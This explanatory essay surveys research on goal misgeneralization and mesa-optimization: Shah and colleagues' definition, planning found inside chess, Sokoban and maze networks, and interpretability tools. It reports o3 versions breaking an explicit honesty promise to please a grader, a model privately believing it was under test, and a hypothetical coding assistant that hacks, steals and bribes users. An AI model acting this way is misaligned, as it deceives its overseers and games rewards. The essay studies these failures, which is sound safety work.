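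### A definition with no inner goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a three-step definition intended not to depend on reinforcement learning or on any particular internal structure.

1. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning would make it do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch.
2. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well, with no tuning.
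3. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead.

Shah and colleagues wrote that the model need not represent a goal internally or "desire" to pursue it. Their definition is stricter than that of Langosco and colleagues in one respect, because it requires the model to be able to do the intended task in the new setting.

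Their main example is an agent that must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, it often had an expert partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. At test time, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully past obstacles and kept losing reward, even though it could observe its past rewards. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. Nobody had designed the agent to fail; Shah and colleagues learned of the behaviour from a colleague on another project.

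When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. They did not count this as goal misgeneralization because the agent did not appear to be competently pursuing any goal.

The definition also covers systems that do search. In another example, an assistant learns how much weight a traveller gives to price, stops and night flights, then picks the flight with the highest total. The traveller dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. In the training examples, however, she always chose a non-stop night flight over one with a stop, and weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices equally well. The assistant then has to choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight at price 4 and a night flight at price 8. The traveller's weights give −4 and −11, so she would take the day flight. The wrong weights give 4 and 10, so the assistant books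 the expensive night flight.

Dropping search from the definition does not show that systems without search are dangerous. In the most detailed catastrophe that Shah and colleagues imagine, a programming assistant has the goal of getting users to click "merge" on its code, so it plans to hack other computers, steal billions of dollars and bribe the users. The story, which they consider implausible as written, depends on planning, as Hubinger would have predicted. The anti-expert follower is better evidence for Barnett's side because it showed no sign of a plan and still did worse than an idle agent, although the harm was only a low score in a simulation.

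### Four agents and three labels

The terms classify the same agents differently.

| Agent | Mesa-optimizer (2019 sense)? | Goal misgeneralization? | Malign generalization (Barnett's sense)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based key-seeker | No | Yes, if a little tuning would make it seek chests | Probably not |
| Planner that searches for routes to keys | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Probably not |
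| Anti-expert follower | Unknown | Yes | Yes, judged by its score |
| Agent stuck with a flipped view | Unknown | No | No |

The anti-expert follower and the stuck agent are the same trained network, so it is a mesa-optimizer in both rows or in neither. The two broader labels change between the rows because they describe how a system behaves in a particular setting, while "mesa-optimizer" describes how it works.

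The key-seeker is probably not malign in Barnett's sense, since opening a few chests is better than opening none. Langosco and colleagues discounted reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a 30-step detour for extra keys reduces the value of a chest by only 3 per cent. Hoarding keys loses a lot of reward mainly when the episode ends with chests still closed. The planner is probably not malign either, because it leaves the same chests closed.

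### Objections to inferring goals from behaviour

A goal inferred from everything an agent would ever do may only restate the agent's behaviour. The 2021 group raised this problem about its own vocabulary. A perfect inference procedure that assumes the agent never errs will find some objective for which every action was optimal. Every agent would then count as capable, and anyone who knew an agent's behaviour in every situation would already know whether it was safe, without inferring a goal. A procedure that allows for errors has to distinguish them from odd preferences, and nobody has a general rule for doing so. Using only behaviour seen in training doesn't help, because many goals fit it.

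The practical reply is to restrict the goals an observer may propose. In the grid experiment, the only candidates were goals of reaching a particular square. Shah and colleagues required their examples to involve a non-trivial task at which the model was nearly optimal, which is meant to exclude descriptions such as "it wants to be stuck near the top of the map". Researchers still choose the restrictions, but unlike a restatement of past behaviour, a goal chosen this way can yield predictions that turn out to be false. The CoinRun agent's goal might have been to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which counts against the wall as its goal.

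Failures of capability are also hard to separate from failures of goal. One could say that the CoinRun agent never learned the skill of finding coins, and a commenter suggested that every robustness failure could be described as a failure of goal. The 2021 group conceded that there was no sharp line and proposed a spectrum. They still thought the distinction worth making, because an inept model can only cause accidents, while a capable one can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

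An experiment by Shah and colleagues supports the idea of a spectrum. They trained agents to collect apples while avoiding monsters, with shields for protection. Agents trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. But they still collected some apples, so their behaviour fell between the intended goal and a simple preference for shields. The tuning test in the 2022 definition helps with such cases but doesn't settle them, because it doesn't specify how much tuning is "a little", and Shah and colleagues called their definition of capability provisional.

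They also admitted that their account does not predict which goal a model will learn, only that training could produce either the intended goal or another that fits the same data. Experiments have not yet revealed a simple rule. In one of the mazes of Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Brown and Young's agents, by contrast, tended to generalize by shape. A researcher who had studied maze-solving networks complained that one can nearly always find a reward function that fits behaviour after the fact, which does not help predict it.

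This objection limits what the term can explain, but the narrow definition has much the same gap, since someone can know that a model searches without knowing what it searches for. The regret-based method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues also shows that prevention does not always require predicting the wrong goal. The method does require access to levels where the wrong goal and the intended goal lead to different behavior, and a reward that is correct in those levels. Developers of a system for open-ended use may have neither.

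### How researchers use the terms now

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use "goal misgeneralization" for policies that behave "as if" they were pursuing the wrong goal, whether or not the policies use search. They present it as a later name for what Christiano called malign failure and credit Barnett with the maze. Brown and Young (2026) also relied on behaviour, inferring their agents' preferences from the objects the agents reached. Barnett's "malign generalization" only partly overlaps with goal misgeneralization, because Barnett's term requires an outcome worse than complete failure but not an apparent goal. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* emphasises consequences, as Barnett did. Carlsmith thinks the most fundamental problem is "generalization without room for mistakes", which roughly means ensuring that AIs reject catastrophically dangerous behaviour.

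"Inner alignment" remains ambiguous. Hubinger's 2020 definitions restrict it to mesa-optimizers, while Shah and colleagues treat inner misalignment and goal misgeneralization as the same thing. They also describe mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization. This doesn't fit the 2019 definition, under which a mesa-optimizer's objective can match the base objective, and a mesa-optimizer like that has not misgeneralized.

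## What is known about search inside trained networks

Langosco and colleagues watched their agents play, while other researchers have looked inside game-playing networks. It is easy to read too much into the latter results, because a network can look ahead without representing an objective, or represent an objective that isn't the reason it fails in new situations. The danger described in 2019 arises only if a network looks ahead, is guided by an objective it represents, and fails because that objective is the wrong one.

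### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network gives a probability for every legal move in a position in a single pass, and it reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess even without the search program.

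From 900,000 chess puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because simple pattern recognition was least likely to explain those solutions. They then altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela's answer changed but the weaker network's barely did. They ran Leela on the original puzzle again, replacing its internal activity at one square at a time with the activity from the altered position. If the replacement spoiled Leela's answer, the original activity at that square carried information the network needed.

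One important square was the destination of Leela's next move after the opponent's reply. Copying activity there, in a middle layer, lowered the odds of the correct move enough to reduce a 50 per cent probability to 13 per cent. Copying activity to the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, would on average have reduced it only to about 37 per cent. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information out of a network's activity, predicted the later move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy.

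The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of Leela with random weights. This control matters because probes, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions. Neither study identifies an objective that Leela uses to score the lines. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles that the network "forgets" and argues that learned priors,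 roughly habits of play, can override the look-ahead.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of its rules. They counted the network as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

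Their probes predicted which way the agent would later push a box from each square. These directions usually formed connected routes, which grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The routes improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

To test whether these plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent to walk, and edited its internal activity to favour the long one. The agent took the long path and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer edited, compared with about 30 per cent for random edits. Edits to a box's planned route worked less often, in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. It is mainly examples in which a route appeared, turned out to be blocked and was replaced by another.

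In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Its internal activity is arranged in channels, each a grid matching the board. High activity at a square in a "push right" channel means a box reaching that square will go right. The network's weights extend each route a few squares at a time. Obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. When the network represents two routes for the same box, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold plans lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while wiping the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent.

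Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers which act as agents exist. That seems fair, since the network produces candidate routes, gives them something like values and keeps the strongest. But the values match the training reward imperfectly. Each step in the game subtracts 0.1 points, so shorter routes are better, yet the activity along a route doesn't reflect its length. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to its target sooner, and it selects the route that connects first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

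This complicates Hubinger's argument that search would make a system easier to inspect. Someone who read the objective off these channels would wrongly conclude that the agent has no preference between long and short routes, because part of what the agent prefers is built into the search process. Taufeeque and colleagues call the mismatch benign, so the network is an example of search without a dangerous failure.

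### A maze-solver with several goals

The maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese misgeneralizes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a version trained with the cheese always in a five-by-five region in the top right corner. The researchers placed it in about 5,000 new mazes where it had to choose, at a fork, between the cheese and the corner.

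The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so "reach the corner" is a poor summary of its goal. A simple statistical model that used three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese affected the choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps to it. A planner trying to reach the cheese in as few steps as possible should respond to the step count, while a rule triggered by nearby cheese could easily respond to straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals, depending on context.

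They also found 11 channels, out of 128 at one point in the network, that track the cheese. Replacing these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's preferred move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising just one of the 32,768 values at that point often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, although it was hard to steer to some places.

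The network therefore represents a goal, in the sense of a place to go. The experiments don't show whether it scores possible routes against that goal. The cheese channels also track the *intended* goal. The failure comes from whatever sometimes makes the network favour the corner over the cheese, and a tool that found only those channels would miss it. Hubinger could describe this as one objective with several branches, as he did with Barnett's switch-case agent, but three distances don't reliably predict which branch will apply. Of the networks discussed here, this one is closest to what Barnett had in mind, a capable system whose misbehaviour has no single objective behind it.

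### Another meaning of "mesa-optimization"

Research on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a pattern from its prompt, uses "mesa-optimization" differently. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, hypothesize that a trained network uses steps of gradient descent inside its layers to fit a small predictive model to the text it has seen so far. Suppose a prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the small model predicts *wx* from *x*. Starting from *w* = 0 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on half the summed squared error moves *w* to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. This is optimization inside a trained model, but it minimizes prediction error on the prompt and doesn't choose actions to bring about an outcome, so it is little evidence about whether agents search for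 plans.

### Planning and written reasoning in language models

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but they sometimes prepare for a word well before writing it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found internal activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and wrote different words leading up to it.

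The model thus had more than one candidate ending, and the ending it chose shaped the words before it. It is less clear how it chose between candidates, or whether it scored them against anything it represents as an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues add that such explanations hold only for the prompts researchers tested, whereas their own analysis of a network's weights applies to every input.

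Current models do much of their planning in text that people can read. A reasoning model may write out three ways to fix a program, note which would pass the tests and choose one. Whether this meets the 2019 definition depends on what counts as the system. The network may do no search in a single pass, but together with the text it writes and rereads, it generates options, compares them with a stated goal and picks one. Barnett counted the person with the spreadsheet as an optimizer, so a model that does the same in text should arguably count too.

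On that reading, explicit search is now common, but this supports the 2019 account less than it might seem to, because the objective in the text often comes from the user, such as passing the tests, rather than from training. Training determines which objectives the model adopts, from whom, and when it drops them, and a collection of learned habits could be enough to control this. This resembles Barnett's agent with search subroutines, in which the fault lay in the outer loop.

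A model's written reasoning may also be a poor record of what determines its action. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models are doing more of their search internally instead of in writing, their written reasoning will reveal less of it.

### Models that follow the grader

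In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores a language model's work. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward, and during training these can produce identical behavior. To distinguish them, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what models believed about the grader. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

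They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that a grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty. For the other, they swapped the preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
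|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In a separate set of coding tests about style, the influence of the grader's preferences also tended to grow over the run. Results for pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little.

This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affect what these models do, and that training increased the effect, but it doesn't show explicit search. A model that listed its possible actions, estimated the grader's score for each and took the highest would break the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion. So would a model that only had a habit of doing what it had learned graders like. A better test would use a grader whose preferences favour an action nobody had described to the models, so that they had to work it out.

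The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. The two could behave very differently when no grader is evaluating them, and this difference may matter more in practice than whether the model searches. More varied training levels corrected the key-collectors, but they may not correct a reward-seeker, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores well on every level.

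### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models do, by splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. If all of an archer's arrows land 3 centimetres left of the target, bias² is 9 and variance is 0. If half of a second archer's arrows land 3 centimetres left and half land 3 centimetres right, bias² is 0 and variance is 9. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by the sum of bias² and variance, so the first archer scores 0 and the second scores 1.

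The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In most tests, they sampled at least 30 answers per question. Errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. The pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so it can't be fully explained by harder questions taking longer. Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second effect was less clear.

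Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a bad goal. That would favour Barnett's broad term, which covers accidents if they are bad enough. But incoherence measures how consistently a model behaves, not whether it searches. Barnett's lunar lander would steer into the red crater every time and score 0 on incoherence without searching. A planner with a bad goal could score high if it often bungled its plans. The late version of o3 shows that a model can be quite consistent about which side it takes in a conflict, however it behaves on hard science questions. Hägele and colleagues also tested models from 2025, which are well behind the best current ones.

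### Reading off an objective

Hubinger's hope of inspecting objectives directly has partly come true in the Sokoban network, but work on large language models has changed direction. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by breaking it into components and describing how they interact. The team now prioritises work likely to help safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity for misbehaviour that its written reasoning doesn't reveal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

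*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools for studying a model's internal activity. One copy of the model learns to describe the activity in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method uncovered cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

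Such a tool doesn't need the model to contain a separate objective, so it better suits the systems Barnett worried about. It could help with a model that has many shifting motives, like Bob the part-time escaper. But it describes the model's state at one moment, and a list of such states doesn't provide a goal that could be used to predict behaviour in new situations. Its training also rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions. Lindsey does not yet consider tools of this kind reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

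Some researchers still want a full account of how networks work. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends that goal and points to progress in finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of the circuits inside networks. The Sokoban work gives some idea of how much is left to explain. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels in the part of the network that holds its plans and could not say what 21 of them were for, even though the network plays only one puzzle game.
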